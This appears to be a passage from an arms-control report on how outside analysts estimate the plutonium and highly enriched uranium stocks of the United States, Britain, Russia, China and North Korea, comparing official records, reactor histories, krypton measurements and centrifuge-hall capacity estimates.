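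Albright, Berkhout and Walker had no official figure for the British stock, so Britain is a more independent test than the United States, though a much smaller one. Britain also shows the risk of missing a foreign transfer, which matters more in small programmes. Between 1959 and 1980 the United States gave Britain 7.5 t of HEU and 6.7 kg of tritium in exchange for 5.4 t of plutonium. That HEU equals about a third of the British stock of 21.9 t, and Britain had stopped making its own for defence in 1962. An outsider who looked only at the capacity of the British enrichment plant would have missed it. The Princeton group had found the barter agreement and put the shipment at 6 ± 3 t. The censors who prepared the American uranium history for release deleted the total sent to Britain, though the Department had printed the 7.5 t in its plutonium account ten years earlier.

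### The gap in the owner's own books

An owner calculates its inventory difference by adding up everything it produced or received, subtracting everything it used, shipped, discarded or lost to decay, and comparing the result with its measured stock.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) reports that the government had produced or acquired 111.4 t of plutonium by 1994. It had removed 9.2 t, including 3.4 t in tests and in war, 3.4 t in waste, and smaller amounts through fission, decay and transfers. On paper, that left 102.2 t, or 102.3 t after a small adjustment for rounding and classified transactions. The measured stock was 99.5 t, which is 2.8 t less. This inventory difference is 2.5% of everything acquired. At 5 kg a weapon, it would be enough for 560 weapons, and it is almost three times the yearly violation that the Princeton group wanted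 a treaty to detect.

There is little reason to think that anyone stole the missing plutonium. The amount missing fell to 2.4 t between 1994 and 2009 because workers closing old plants recovered 0.3 t at Rocky Flats in Colorado and 0.1 t at Hanford. The Department attributes another 0.8 t to waste that Rocky Flats shipped to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s with paperwork that understated its plutonium content. It also raised its estimate of plutonium in waste from 3.9 to 9.7 t. Most of the increase was material it had newly decided to discard, but about 1.4 t came from better measurements, revised records and a commercial site that the first account had left out. The waste estimate is now 1.9 t higher than the 7.8 t recorded as discarded, which would account for most of the missing 2.4 t.

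*Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, from the Institute for Policy Studies, argues instead that the extra waste implies that the reactors made 0.4 to 3 t more plutonium than the Department has reported. The Department has kept its production figure at 103.4 t and treats the waste as material that it had already counted and then mislaid. Both explanations fit the same totals, and choosing between them would take new measurements, for instance of the graphite in the old reactors. The dispute concerns at most 3% of production, which is much smaller than the error in the outside estimate for Savannah River.

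In Britain the gap was in the opposite direction. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* compares records from the Aldermaston weapon laboratory with the stock in March 1999. According to the records, the laboratory received 16.83 t and sent out 13.61 t, which should have left 3.22 t, but the Ministry had 3.51 t. The surplus of 0.29 t is 1.7% of what the laboratory received, which the Ministry considered reasonable, but it is over 8% of the remaining stock. Inventory differences grow with the amount of material that passes through a plant, so the percentage uncertainty can be much larger for a small remaining stock than for the large flow that produced it. The Ministry has warned against relying too heavily on such histories to verify disarmament, because early record-keeping was poor and some records no longer exist.

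Official totals can also change for reasons unrelated to missing material. In June 1994 the Department estimated that the United States had made 994 t of HEU. The later history raised this by 51 t, more than twice the entire British stock, to 1,045 t. It also corrected the cumulative inventory difference at one of the Oak Ridge enrichment sites from −43 to +113 kg of uranium-235, because someone had reported the figure for 1987 alone as the total for all years.

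Modern accounting is much more precise. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2021/22* reports an apparent shortfall of 2.9 kg of plutonium for the year at Sellafield, the main British reprocessing site. But most of the American plutonium dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when instruments were cruder, and the material that reactor operators discarded or used in tests at the time cannot be reweighed.

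## Russian and Chinese stocks: estimates without an official figure

Neither Russia nor China has published how much plutonium or HEU it made for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IPFM releases Global Fissile Material Report* (2010) lists both among six nuclear-armed states that have not declared their holdings, along with France, India, Israel and Pakistan. Outside estimates therefore can't be checked against an official figure, but they have changed as new documents appeared. The estimates for Russia fell and their ranges narrowed. The estimate of China's plutonium rose by 60% in six years, to well above the range first given.

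### Krypton in the air

In the 1980s Western analysts knew very little about the power of Soviet reactors. The Princeton group that had estimated the American stock from reactor heat could only set a rough upper limit for the Soviet one, using krypton-85, a radioactive gas.

About three in every thousand fissions of uranium-235 produce an atom of krypton-85. The gas stays inside the fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so the plants of that period let it out through their stacks. Winds spread it through the northern hemisphere within months, so air samples from a few places are enough to calculate how much the whole atmosphere holds. Its half-life is 10.8 years, which means that about 6% of it decays each year. The calculation has four steps:

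1. Convert the measured concentration into a total for the atmosphere, year by year.
2. Work out each year's release, which is the rise in the total plus the 6% that decayed.
3. Subtract the releases of every other country that reprocessed fuel, and a small amount from nuclear explosions.
4. Convert the remainder into plutonium. A megawatt-day of reactor heat produces about 0.42 curies of krypton-85 and 0.9 g of plutonium, so each gram of plutonium corresponds to a little under half a curie.

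At that ratio, the 145 t of plutonium that later analysts think the Soviet Union produced would have released nearly 70 million curies.

Subtracting the other countries is the weakest step. Suppose the world's plants released 100 units of krypton, 60 of them outside the Soviet Union, and analysts know both figures to within 5%. The Soviet remainder is then 40 units with an error of about 6, or 15%. The remainder also includes any source the analyst failed to subtract. Soviet plants reprocessed fuel from submarines, research reactors and power stations as well as from the plutonium reactors, and HEU fuel releases krypton but produces hardly any plutonium. Most of these mistakes make the Soviet figure too high, so the result is best read as an upper limit. Like the strontium and caesium check at Hanford, the method also misses tritium production.

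### Soviet plutonium, reactor by reactor

According to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011), the secrecy around the Soviet weapon complex lifted in 1995. The government still did not release production totals, but historical documents and memoirs about the reactors began to appear. Diakov used these to reconstruct the reactors' design and operation, a better method than assuming how much power each reactor ran at, as earlier analysts had done.

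The Soviet Union built twelve graphite reactors to make plutonium at three closed cities in the Urals and Siberia. According to the Russian entry in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*, the first started in June 1948 and the last shut down in April 2010. In Diakov's data for one of the Siberian reactors, a tonne of fuel contained 420 g of plutonium after producing 468 megawatt-days of heat, or 0.9 g per megawatt-day. At that yield, making 145 t of plutonium would take about 161 million megawatt-days, 40% more than the Hanford and Savannah River reactors had produced by 1983.

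Some of the 145 t has been lost or used. The reprocessing plants lost more than 10% of the plutonium to waste in the 1950s and 3 to 5% by the mid-1960s, shaping the metal into weapon parts lost about 5%, and nuclear tests consumed some as well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) gives the remaining stock as 128 ± 8 t, citing Diakov and IPFM.

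This range is much narrower than the one analysts used shortly before. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) put the stock at about 145 t of plutonium and 950 t of HEU, each with an uncertainty of at least 30%. An older production estimate from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Russian research group, agrees quite well with the new one. It put Cold War plutonium production at about 126 t. Three reactors kept running after that to heat nearby cities, and at about 500 kg a year each they would have made the remaining 19 t in thirteen years.

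The uncertainty of ± 8 t is 6% of the estimate, which looks optimistic. The Princeton estimate for the United States was about 14% too high after the dates are aligned, even though it started from official heat data. The error may be smaller for Russia because the Soviet Union built separate reactors for tritium from the early 1950s, so its plutonium reactors probably diverted fewer neutrons than those at Savannah River. No outsider has tested the figure against a physical measurement, such as an analysis of graphite from the closed reactors.

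### Soviet enriched uranium

Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, reconstructed HEU production at the four Soviet enrichment plants. He estimated their total separative work through the end of 1987, then subtracted the work that went to other uses.

| | Million SWU |
|---|---|
| All separative work to the end of 1987 | 400 |
| Fuel for power reactors, including 40 million SWU sold to Western Europe | −107 |
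| Fuel for submarines, warships and icebreakers | −28.5 |
| Fuel for research reactors | −0.5 |
| Left for weapon-grade uranium | 264 |

Podvig assumed that the feed was uranium recovered from the plutonium reactors. This uranium had slightly less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and he assumed that the tails averaged 0.265%. With those values, a kilogram of 90% HEU takes about 211 SWU, so 264 million SWU gives 1,250 t. Official statements helped him date the end of production. The Soviet government announced in 1989 that it was ceasing to make HEU, though it had actually stopped the year before.

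The capacity of the plants was harder to establish. Published histories tend to describe it in ratios, such as that the largest plant, at Novouralsk in the Urals, reached 100 times its 1950 output by about 1957, or that a later modernisation doubled its capacity. Podvig converted these ratios to SWU using what he knew about each generation of machine. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the dates of the upgrades. Novouralsk grew from about 6.2 million SWU a year in 1971 to 9.5 million in 1979. If the whole expansion had come a year later, the plant would have done 3.3 million SWU less work, enough for 16 t of HEU, which is more than China's entire estimated stock.

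He put the error in total separative work at 5%. Combined with the uncertainty about reactor fuel, this gives an error of ± 110 t of HEU. Uncertainty about the tails assay adds another ± 40 t, and treating the two errors as independent gives a total of ± 120 t. He assumed an average tails assay between 0.25 and 0.3%, although reported values run from 0.2 to 0.36%. An average of 0.36% is unlikely, but it would raise estimated production to over 1,400 t, outside his range.

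By September 2010 Russia had used or diluted about 489 t. Most of this was the 400 t of weapon uranium it had blended down into reactor fuel for the United States under a 1993 agreement for 500 t. This left 760 ± 120 t, which Podvig expected to fall to about 655 t once the agreement ended in 2013. The amounts removed are known fairly well, so subtracting them reduces the stock but not the error in tonnes. An uncertainty of 10% in production became 16% of the stock in 2010 and would be 18% of 655 t. The agreement also sets a lower limit on production, since Russia must have made at least the 500 t it sold.

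Russia's HEU range is the widest in tonnes of any state because the Soviet Union made the most HEU and the same plants also did a great deal of other work. The United States made 1,045 t, but it has published the figure. The Russian uncertainty of ± 120 t is larger than the combined estimated military HEU of Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan, about 73 t. Some organisations give narrower ranges. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) considers 617 to 680 t likely for Russia's total, a range a quarter as wide as Podvig's. If Podvig is right about the plant histories, the evidence does not support that much precision.

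### China's plutonium and a reactor that was too small

China made its weapon plutonium in two reactors, one at Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert and one at Guangyuan in Sichuan. Estimates of how much they produced differ mainly because analysts disagreed about how powerful the reactors were.

| Estimate | Reactor power | Produced (t) | Stock (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy, 1999 | not public | not public | 1.7–2.8 |
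| Wright and Gronlund, 2003 | allowed for a much larger reactor at Guangyuan | 2–5 | not given |
| Zhang, 2011 | about 250 MWt each | 2 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.5 |
| Zhang, 2017 | 600 MWt each | 3.2 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |

*A History of China's Plutonium Production*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American research and advocacy group, calls the estimate by David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, who worked there, "necessarily rough". Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist who trained at China's nuclear weapon laboratory, then published a lower and narrower estimate. Zhang (2011), *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, estimated production at 2 t, at the low end of most earlier independent estimates, which ran from 2.1 to 6.6 t. IPFM adopted his stock figure of 1.8 ± 0.5 t. The UCS's *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* attributed the gap to Wright and Gronlund's upper bound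 of 5 t, which had allowed for a considerably larger reactor at Guangyuan than Zhang thought China had built.

Six years later, Zhang concluded in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017) that both reactors were larger. He cites a 1990 article in *Advances in Earth Science* in which two Chinese nuclear officials gave the design power of each production reactor as 600 MWt. Other evidence fits this figure. According to Chinese accounts, workers in the late 1970s turned Jiuquan into a "1.2 reactor" and Guangyuan into a "1.3 reactor", making "2.5 reactors" together. The addition works only if both had the same original power. A third, unfinished reactor of 600 MWt had 2,001 fuel channels, the same number as two Soviet reactors in Siberia, one of which ran at 1,200 MWt after upgrades.

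Satellite images could not have settled whether the Jiuquan reactor's power was 250 or 600 MWt. Jiuquan has six cooling towers about 30 m wide at the top, and each could remove between 14 and 140 MW of heat, depending on the weather and how hard the reactor was running. Together they could remove between 84 and 840 MW, a range that includes both figures.

If nothing else had changed, raising the power from 250 to 600 MWt would have multiplied production by 2.4, to 4.8 t. Zhang's new total was 3.2 t because he also had better information on when and how well the reactors ran:

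- Jiuquan started in October 1966, but it had reached only 0.5% of its design power by December 1967. Fuel melted in one of its channels in January 1969. At the end of 1973 a leaking water tank under the core shut it down for 103 days, and it reached full power only in mid-1975. Plant 404, the complex that ran it, cut production sharply after 1980, and the reactor had closed by November 1986.
- Guangyuan started in December 1973 and took only ten months to reach full power, because its operators had learned from Jiuquan. It probably shut down in 1984, though a former engineer there puts the end of operation in 1986.

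Zhang estimates that Jiuquan produced 2,200 gigawatt-days of heat. Running at 600 MWt for 80% of the same twenty years would have produced about 3,500. The shutdown dates also affect the estimate. Wright and Gronlund had assumed that China stopped production around 1990, and at the reduced rates of the 1980s, each extra year would have added roughly 100 kg of plutonium per reactor.

The two reactors together produced 3,800 gigawatt-days. At 0.9 g per megawatt-day, a yield Zhang took from Diakov's figure for a Siberian reactor, they would have made 3.4 t of plutonium. Zhang subtracted 120 to 240 kg for plutonium China gave up by making tritium in the same reactors, 160 kg for processing losses and 200 kg for about 38 nuclear tests, leaving roughly 2.9 t.

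Zhang's ± 20% depends mostly on a guess about the 1980s. Chinese sources report that production fell but not by how much, so he assumed a cut of half. A cut of a quarter or of three quarters would change the total by 560 kg. His capacity factor of 80% is also somewhat doubtful. He bases it on an official Chinese history that reports 288 days of operation a year, rising to 324, but reactors can operate below full power, and the Hanford reactors reached only 64% of their capacity in their best year. The same 64% in China would lower his production figure to about 2.6 t, the bottom of his range. The Institute for Science and International Security assumed at most about 60% until 1980, along with lower reactor power, and estimated production at only 1.6 to 2.4 t.

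The 2017 stock figure of 2.9 t is 0.6 t above the top of the range Zhang gave in 2011. His 2017 conference paper, *The History of Plutonium Production in China*, quotes the earlier range as ± 0.7 t, which still does not reach 2.9 t. The earlier range covered variation around a 250 MWt reactor, such as a few more or fewer operating days, but did not allow for 250 MWt being wrong by a factor of 2.4. Wright and Gronlund's range of 2 to 5 t was much less precise, but they had treated the size of the reactor as unknown, and their range includes the revised production figure of 3.2 t.

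Zhang's 2011 article appeared in an issue of *Science & Global Security* whose *Editors' Note* (2011) said that independent analysts could make "consistent and increasingly detailed estimates" for states that do not publish their production. The China estimate was detailed and agreed with an American government figure, but its 250 MWt value was wrong if the 1990 article is right. Treating the small uncertainties more carefully could not have corrected that error.

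### China's enriched uranium

Zhang's HEU estimate moved in the opposite direction and by less, from 16 ± 4 t in 2011 to 14 ± 3 t in 2017, so the new figure was within the old range. China made its HEU at two plants, Lanzhou and Heping, using gaseous diffusion, an older process that pumps uranium gas through membranes. Zhang derived Lanzhou's capacity from two remarks in Chinese sources. According to one, the centrifuge plant that replaced the diffusion plant in 2001, rated at 500,000 SWU a year, had twice its capacity. According to the other, the diffusion plant had ended up at 2.5 times its design capacity. Together they imply an original capacity of 100,000 SWU a year.

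He calculated that the two plants did 3.38 million SWU of work before China stopped making HEU for weapons. After subtracting reactor fuel, losses, tests and the extra work of enriching recovered uranium, about 2.7 million SWU remained, enough for 14 t of HEU. The largest known uncertainty is the tails assay, since 0.4% instead of 0.3% would give 13% more HEU.

American intelligence had also misjudged these plants. US analysts watched Lanzhou from about 1959 but thought the building was too small to make weapon-grade uranium. They were surprised when air samples showed that China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had used a uranium bomb. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency overcorrected and credited Heping with 750 to 2,950 kg of HEU a year. Zhang's capacity figures imply less than 400 kg for that year.

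The HEU estimate also depends on an assumption that could make it wrong in the same way as the 250 MWt figure. China has never announced that Heping stopped making HEU for weapons. Zhang infers from government policy and conversations with Chinese experts that it stopped in 1987. The plant was still operating in 2017, and at its later capacity it could make about 1.2 t of weapon-grade HEU a year, so three years of undeclared production would exceed the estimate's ± 3 t uncertainty. Zhang acknowledges that his range does not cover such production.

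### From tonnes to warheads

To estimate how many warheads a stockpile could supply, analysts assume an amount of material per warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists used 4 kg of plutonium, and Podvig used 20 kg of HEU. Most modern warheads contain both materials, so the plutonium and HEU numbers below are alternative limits on the size of an arsenal and cannot be added together.

| Stock | Estimate (t) | Warheads at the low end | Central | High end |
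|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, plutonium | 128 ± 8 | 30,000 | 32,000 | 34,000 |
| Russia, HEU in 2010 | 760 ± 120 | 32,000 | 38,000 | 44,000 |
| China, plutonium, 2011 estimate | 1.8 ± 0.5 | 325 | 450 | 575 |
| China, plutonium, 2017 estimate | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 575 | 725 | 875 |
| China, HEU, 2017 estimate | 14 ± 3 | 550 | 700 | 850 |

The uncertainty hardly affects what Russia could build. Kristensen and Korda put its military stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, and even the lowest figure in the table is almost seven times that. The uncertainty would matter far more in a disarmament treaty. If Russia agreed to cut its stockpile to a few hundred warheads, inspectors relying on the outside estimate could not rule out an undeclared reserve of HEU large enough for 6,000 warheads.

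China's stocks are small enough that the uncertainty matters now. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) used Zhang's new figures to argue that limited material would keep China's arsenal far smaller than the American one, and that a treaty ending production would keep it that way. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. At 4 kg each, these would need 2.5 t of plutonium, which is above the top of the 2011 range. This modestly supports the higher figure, but warhead counts themselves depend partly on estimates of fissile material, as Kristensen and Korda say theirs do.

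The assumed amount per warhead is as uncertain as the stock. Asia Business Daily's *China Expected to Gain Capability to Deploy 2,000 Nuclear Warheads by 2035* describes a 2026 report from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, in which 2.9 t is enough for 600 to 1,100 warheads, or 2.6 to 4.8 kg each. At 4.8 kg per warhead, China's 620 or so warheads would need about 3.0 t, slightly more than the stock.

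Existing stocks of fissile material limit the size of an arsenal only while production is stopped. Zhang's 2017 report describes a planned civilian reprocessing plant in China that could separate about 2 t of plutonium a year, equal to two thirds of the country's military stock. *How Much Nuclear Weapons Material Might China Make*, published by NPEC, a Washington nonproliferation group that had commissioned projections from Zhang, concluded that by 2030 China could have material for thousands of additional bombs. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2016, when it declared 40.9 kg.

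IPFM estimates that at the start of 2025 China had about 3 t of plutonium in weapons or available for them, and Russia had about 88 t. The Russian figure is the 128 t stock minus two amounts that Russia had promised not to use in weapons: 15 t from its last three production reactors, covered by a 1997 agreement, and 25 t covered by a 2010 agreement. Russia formally left the 2010 agreement in October 2025. If IPFM counts those 25 t as available for weapons again, its figure for Russia will rise to about 113 t without any new production. That increase is about three times the ± 8 t uncertainty in the stock.

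## North Korea: a visible reactor and uncounted centrifuges

North Korea makes its plutonium in one small reactor, whose cooling is visible in satellite images, and enriches uranium in buildings that look like ordinary factories. Since 2008, outside estimates of its plutonium stock have stayed between 24 and 48 kg. Recent estimates of its highly enriched uranium range from 330 to 2,600 kg.

Unlike Russia and China, North Korea has shown a few foreign scientists its nuclear equipment. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the U.S. weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited the Yongbyon nuclear complex four times between January 2004 and November 2010 with colleagues from Stanford University. The complex's engineers answered some of their questions, and estimates still rely on those answers.

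### Counting the days the reactor ran

The Yongbyon reactor has a graphite core, burns natural uranium and started up in 1986. Analysts call it the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output. Outsiders believed it produced 20 MWt of heat, based on what North Korea told the IAEA in 1992. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) reports that the site's director, Ri Hong Sop, gave the design figure as 25 MWt. The control room dials showed 25 MWt when the Stanford group visited in 2004.

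At 25 MWt and 0.9 g of plutonium per megawatt-day, the reactor produces 22.5 g a day, or 8.2 kg in a year of uninterrupted operation. Hecker puts the practical maximum at 6 kg a year, which corresponds to about 267 days at full power. Because the reactor's power is known to within 25 percent, the main unknown is how many days it ran.

Until 2008 the reactor lost its waste heat through a cooling tower, and the plume of steam was the best sign that it was running. A satellite image shows steam only at the moment it is taken, so analysts had to fill in the days between images and guess the power level. In 2006 the images seemed to show the reactor switching on and off many times. Ri told the Stanford group that it had not, and that operators had lowered the power only for planned inspections of the fuel. Analysts who mistake a month of full operation for a shutdown underestimate plutonium production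 by about 0.7 kg.

North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008 as a goodwill gesture during disarmament talks. When it restarted the reactor in August 2013, it used water from the Kuryong River for cooling instead. In 38 North's *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021), an interview for a website that specialises in North Korea, Hecker says this change made the reactor harder, but not impossible, to monitor. Warm water flowing from a reactor also shows that it is running, and in 2023 the IAEA relied on this sign to judge that a newer reactor at Yongbyon had started.

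Fuel movements show when each run ended. Operators normally shut the reactor down to replace its 8,000 fuel rods, which hold about 50 t of uranium. The rods cool in a pool for several months before going to the on-site reprocessing plant. The first run after the long freeze of the 1990s lasted about 800 days, from January 2003 to the end of March 2005, which is long enough to produce 18 kg of plutonium at full power. The Carnegie Endowment's *Estimates of North Korea’s Possible Nuclear Stockpile* (2005) gives the Institute for Science and International Security's estimate for this fuel as 12 to 19 kg. The upper end implies that the reactor hardly ever stopped. Braun and colleagues later estimated 10 to 14 kg, which implies 55 to 80% of full output.

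Fuel loaded for the next restart, in August 2013, could have produced about 19 kg of plutonium by the end of 2015, but Braun and colleagues thought it contained less than 6 kg because satellite images showed the reactor running intermittently and at low power.

Reprocessing is harder to interpret. In early 2021 the reprocessing plant showed signs of activity, but Hecker could not tell whether workers were separating plutonium or treating waste from an earlier campaign. The distinction made little difference to the total, because the reactor had apparently not run since December 2018 and any plutonium being separated would have been produced by then.

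Between 1986 and the end of 2018, the reactor was available for about 17 or 18 years. Agreements with other governments, refuelling and the lack of a cooling system kept it shut the rest of the time. At 6 kg a year, it could have made at most about 105 kg of plutonium. Albright (2023), in *North Korean Nuclear Weapons Arsenal*, estimates that North Korea had separated 63 kg by the end of 2022, with a 90% range of 56 to 70 kg. A total well below 105 kg is plausible because fuel rods failed often in the early years and the reactor ran poorly after 2013.

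### The 2008 declaration

Of the four secretive states covered so far, only North Korea has given other governments a figure for its plutonium. In June 2008 it delivered a declaration of its nuclear facilities to China, which was hosting talks among six countries. It had already given the United States copies of 18,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant.

North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg of plutonium, according to IPFM's table in Kristensen and Korda, while Braun and colleagues give 30 kg. One total may include the plutonium in the last load of fuel, which was still coming out of the reactor at the time.

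Either figure is consistent with outside estimates. In 2005 Albright's institute estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for 5 to 13 weapons, or 20 to 52 kg at 4 kg per weapon. In 2010 Hecker estimated 24 to 42 kg. The agreement is weak evidence, since the 2005 range was wide and Hecker already knew about the declaration when he made his estimate.

North Korea declared that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used only 2 kg of plutonium. Braun and colleagues call this "not credible" (they date the test to May 2009, evidently a slip, since the declaration came before then). The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg, and Hecker considers 5 kg a reasonable figure for a North Korean plutonium weapon. If the test used 4 or 5 kg, North Korea either had 2 or 3 kg less plutonium left than it claimed or had produced that much more.

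The governments at the talks also could not agree on whether the declaration was complete, and North Korea was still denying that it had any enrichment programme. Nobody finished checking the plutonium figure, because North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009.

Later estimates of the stock are close to the declared one even though the reactor has made more plutonium since, because five more tests have used some of it. IPFM gives 40 kg for the start of 2025. Albright's 63 kg is the total North Korea had separated, without subtracting tests and losses. If all six tests used plutonium, at the 4 kg per weapon that a government source described to him, they used 24 kg. That leaves 39 kg, within a kilogram of IPFM's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since processing losses should have made the remainder smaller. Nobody outside North Korea knows what each test used, which is why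 Hecker's range for the end of 2020 is wide, at 25 to 48 kg.

Tritium production could also distort the estimate, as it did for Savannah River. Hecker thinks the reactor has made enough tritium for perhaps a few hydrogen bombs. Even if this had reduced North Korea's plutonium production by a tenth, the total would fall by only about 6 kg.

### The hall Hecker saw in 2010

On 12 November 2010, engineers at Yongbyon took the Stanford group to a new building and showed them rows of centrifuges through a window. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) reports that Hecker had expected a few small cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. The chief process engineer told him that the hall contained 2,000 machines in six cascades, with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. The hall was making uranium enriched to 3.5% for a power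 reactor, with tails at 0.27%.

Dividing the capacity by the number of machines gives 4 SWU per centrifuge per year. At the 193 SWU that a kilogram of 90% HEU takes with tails at 0.3%, the hall could make:

8,000 ÷ 193 = 41 kg a year

With the engineer's tails assay of 0.27%, a kilogram of highly enriched uranium takes about 202 SWU. This gives 40 kg a year, the same figure Hecker gives, which would be enough for one or two bombs.

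The visitors had only the engineer's word for most of these numbers. He gave the capacity only when pressed, and refused to give the size of the machines. Hecker could not confirm that the hall was running, and thought that cascades of this size normally took longer to bring into operation than North Korea had needed. The figure of 4 SWU is plausible, however. The engineer said that the rotors contained iron, which suggested a steel design that Pakistan had copied from a European machine and later supplied to North Korea. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, find that about 4 SWU also fits customs data on parts the country imported in the early 2000s.

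The hall was in the old fuel-rod plant, which Hecker had visited in February 2008 to verify that North Korea was disabling it. North Korea began rebuilding the plant in April 2009, after the inspectors had left. Despite satellite coverage of the site, no outside analyst noticed that it had become an enrichment plant. Hecker therefore worried most that a plant of the same size or larger, set up to make HEU, might exist somewhere else.

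Such a plant could be small. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Disabling North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Program* describes a system of 3,000 centrifuges. Of these, 2,000 at Yongbyon would enrich uranium to 3.5%, and 1,000 elsewhere would raise it to weapon grade. The system would make about 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Inspectors at Yongbyon would see only low-enriched uranium, even though most of the enrichment work for the bombs took place there.

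### What changes the total

Lewis and Lair estimate the capacity of each centrifuge hall they consider known, at Yongbyon and at Kangson, a site near Pyongyang. They assume 164 centrifuges per cascade and 4 SWU per centrifuge. Their figures imply about 215 SWU per kilogram of HEU.

| Hall | Completed | Centrifuges | HEU per year (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 3,936 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,968 | 37 |
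| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 | 49 |
| Yongbyon, third hall | 2022 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Kangson annex | 2024 | 1,968 | 37 |

These are yearly rates. If every hall had worked at full capacity from the year after its completion until the end of 2025 and made only HEU, the total would be about 2,900 kg. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Assumption | HEU made by the end of 2025 (kg) |
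|---|---|
| All halls at full output | 2,900 |
| Each machine delivers 4.7 SWU instead of 4 | 3,400 |
| Each machine delivers 3.7 SWU instead of 4 | 2,680 |
| Kangson started in 2010 instead of 2003 | 2,390 |
| Machines achieve 70% of their capacity | 2,030 |
| Kangson does not enrich uranium | 1,250 |
| Kangson started in 2010, and machines achieve 70% | 1,670 |
| Kangson does not enrich uranium, and machines achieve 70% | 880 |

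Removing Kangson from the estimate has by far the largest effect on the total. Varying the output per machine, which gets much of the technical discussion, changes the total by less than a fifth in either direction. Start dates matter more for old halls than for new ones. Kangson was finished so early that assuming it started seven years later removes 510 kg, more than the annex would make in thirteen years.

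There is little evidence on how much of the time North Korea's centrifuges sit idle. Hecker told 38 North that centrifuges "pretty much operate 24/7", whereas Albright assumes that North Korea's plants have run into significant inefficiencies when making weapon-grade uranium. Neither gives a percentage of idle time for North Korea's machines.

Some of the enrichment work may have gone into reactor fuel. One load for the new light-water reactor is 4 t of uranium enriched to 3.5%, which takes about 18,000 SWU, the same amount needed to make 90 kg of HEU. Hecker calculated that the original 2,000 centrifuges could have made the first load in two years. Albright assumes that some of Yongbyon's output between 2010 and 2015 was fuel.

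### Did a second plant exist?

The table treats Kangson as a plant that either exists or does not, and for years analysts had to do the same. In *North Korea's Nuclear Capabilities*, Albright estimated that at the end of 2016 North Korea had about 175 kg of weapon-grade uranium if Yongbyon was its only enrichment plant, and about 645 kg if it had a second. His plutonium estimate was 33 kg in both cases.

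Hecker, a leading expert, was convinced in 2010 that another plant existed, because he thought engineers could not have built the Yongbyon hall so quickly without practice elsewhere. But in 2021 he still doubted the public reports that placed it at Kangson, almost twenty years after a 2002 satellite image showed the building there under construction.

When analysts cannot find a centrifuge plant, they usually count what North Korea has bought instead. Centrifuges need maraging steel, strong aluminium alloys, ring magnets and frequency converters. These are hard to make, and governments try to stop states from importing them. Hecker's Stanford team estimated how likely North Korea was to obtain or make these materials, and from that derived a capacity of about 175 kg of HEU a year for all plants combined. Albright uses procurement data to set an upper limit on the number of centrifuges. The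 method covers hidden plants as well as known ones, but it fails if North Korea has learned to make the materials itself. Hecker wrote in 2010 that outsiders knew little about its ability to do so.

North Korea then settled part of the question when its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, walking through centrifuge halls in September 2024 and January 2025. Lewis and Lair identified the first hall as Kangson and the second as Yongbyon. South Korean officials quoted in The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea’s newly unveiled HEU facility as Yongbyon* also placed the second hall at Yongbyon, citing signs of ageing that would be odd in a new, third site.

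VERTIC, a British organisation that studies how to verify arms agreements, calculated in 2023 that North Korea could have produced between 280 kg and 2.1 t of HEU by the end of that year. After the photographs appeared, VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* put the amount at up to 1.8 to 2.6 t by the end of 2025, a much narrower range. The photographs showed that the newer halls held more machines per square metre than VERTIC had assumed, which made its low scenarios much less likely. VERTIC now thinks that 10,000 to 13,000 centrifuges could be working.

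Photographs of a centrifuge's casing do not show how fast its rotor spins. VERTIC assumes 3.7 to 4.7 SWU per machine because the machines look like the ones Hecker described, but notes that their internal design may have improved. The cascades in the pictures also seem to be arranged for low-enriched uranium. VERTIC points out that other cascades may not be shown, or that the operators could run enriched uranium through the same cascades again. The new range depends on the pictures being typical, and state media chose what to photograph.

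### The new plant of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 state media showed Kim in another hall, without saying where it was. Analysts had already been watching a building at Yongbyon. The IAEA had reported a year earlier that the building's size and features resembled Kangson's, and on 8 June 2026 it judged that the layout in the new photographs matched the building. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), an agency report of 28 August identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility, with cascades on both floors and room for up to 28 cascades in total.

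In June 2025, before anyone had seen the inside, Lewis and Lair used satellite images to measure the main hall at about 95 m by 24 m. They calculated that it could hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades, depending on how closely North Korea packed them. Their middle case was 4,592 centrifuges making 85 kg of HEU a year.

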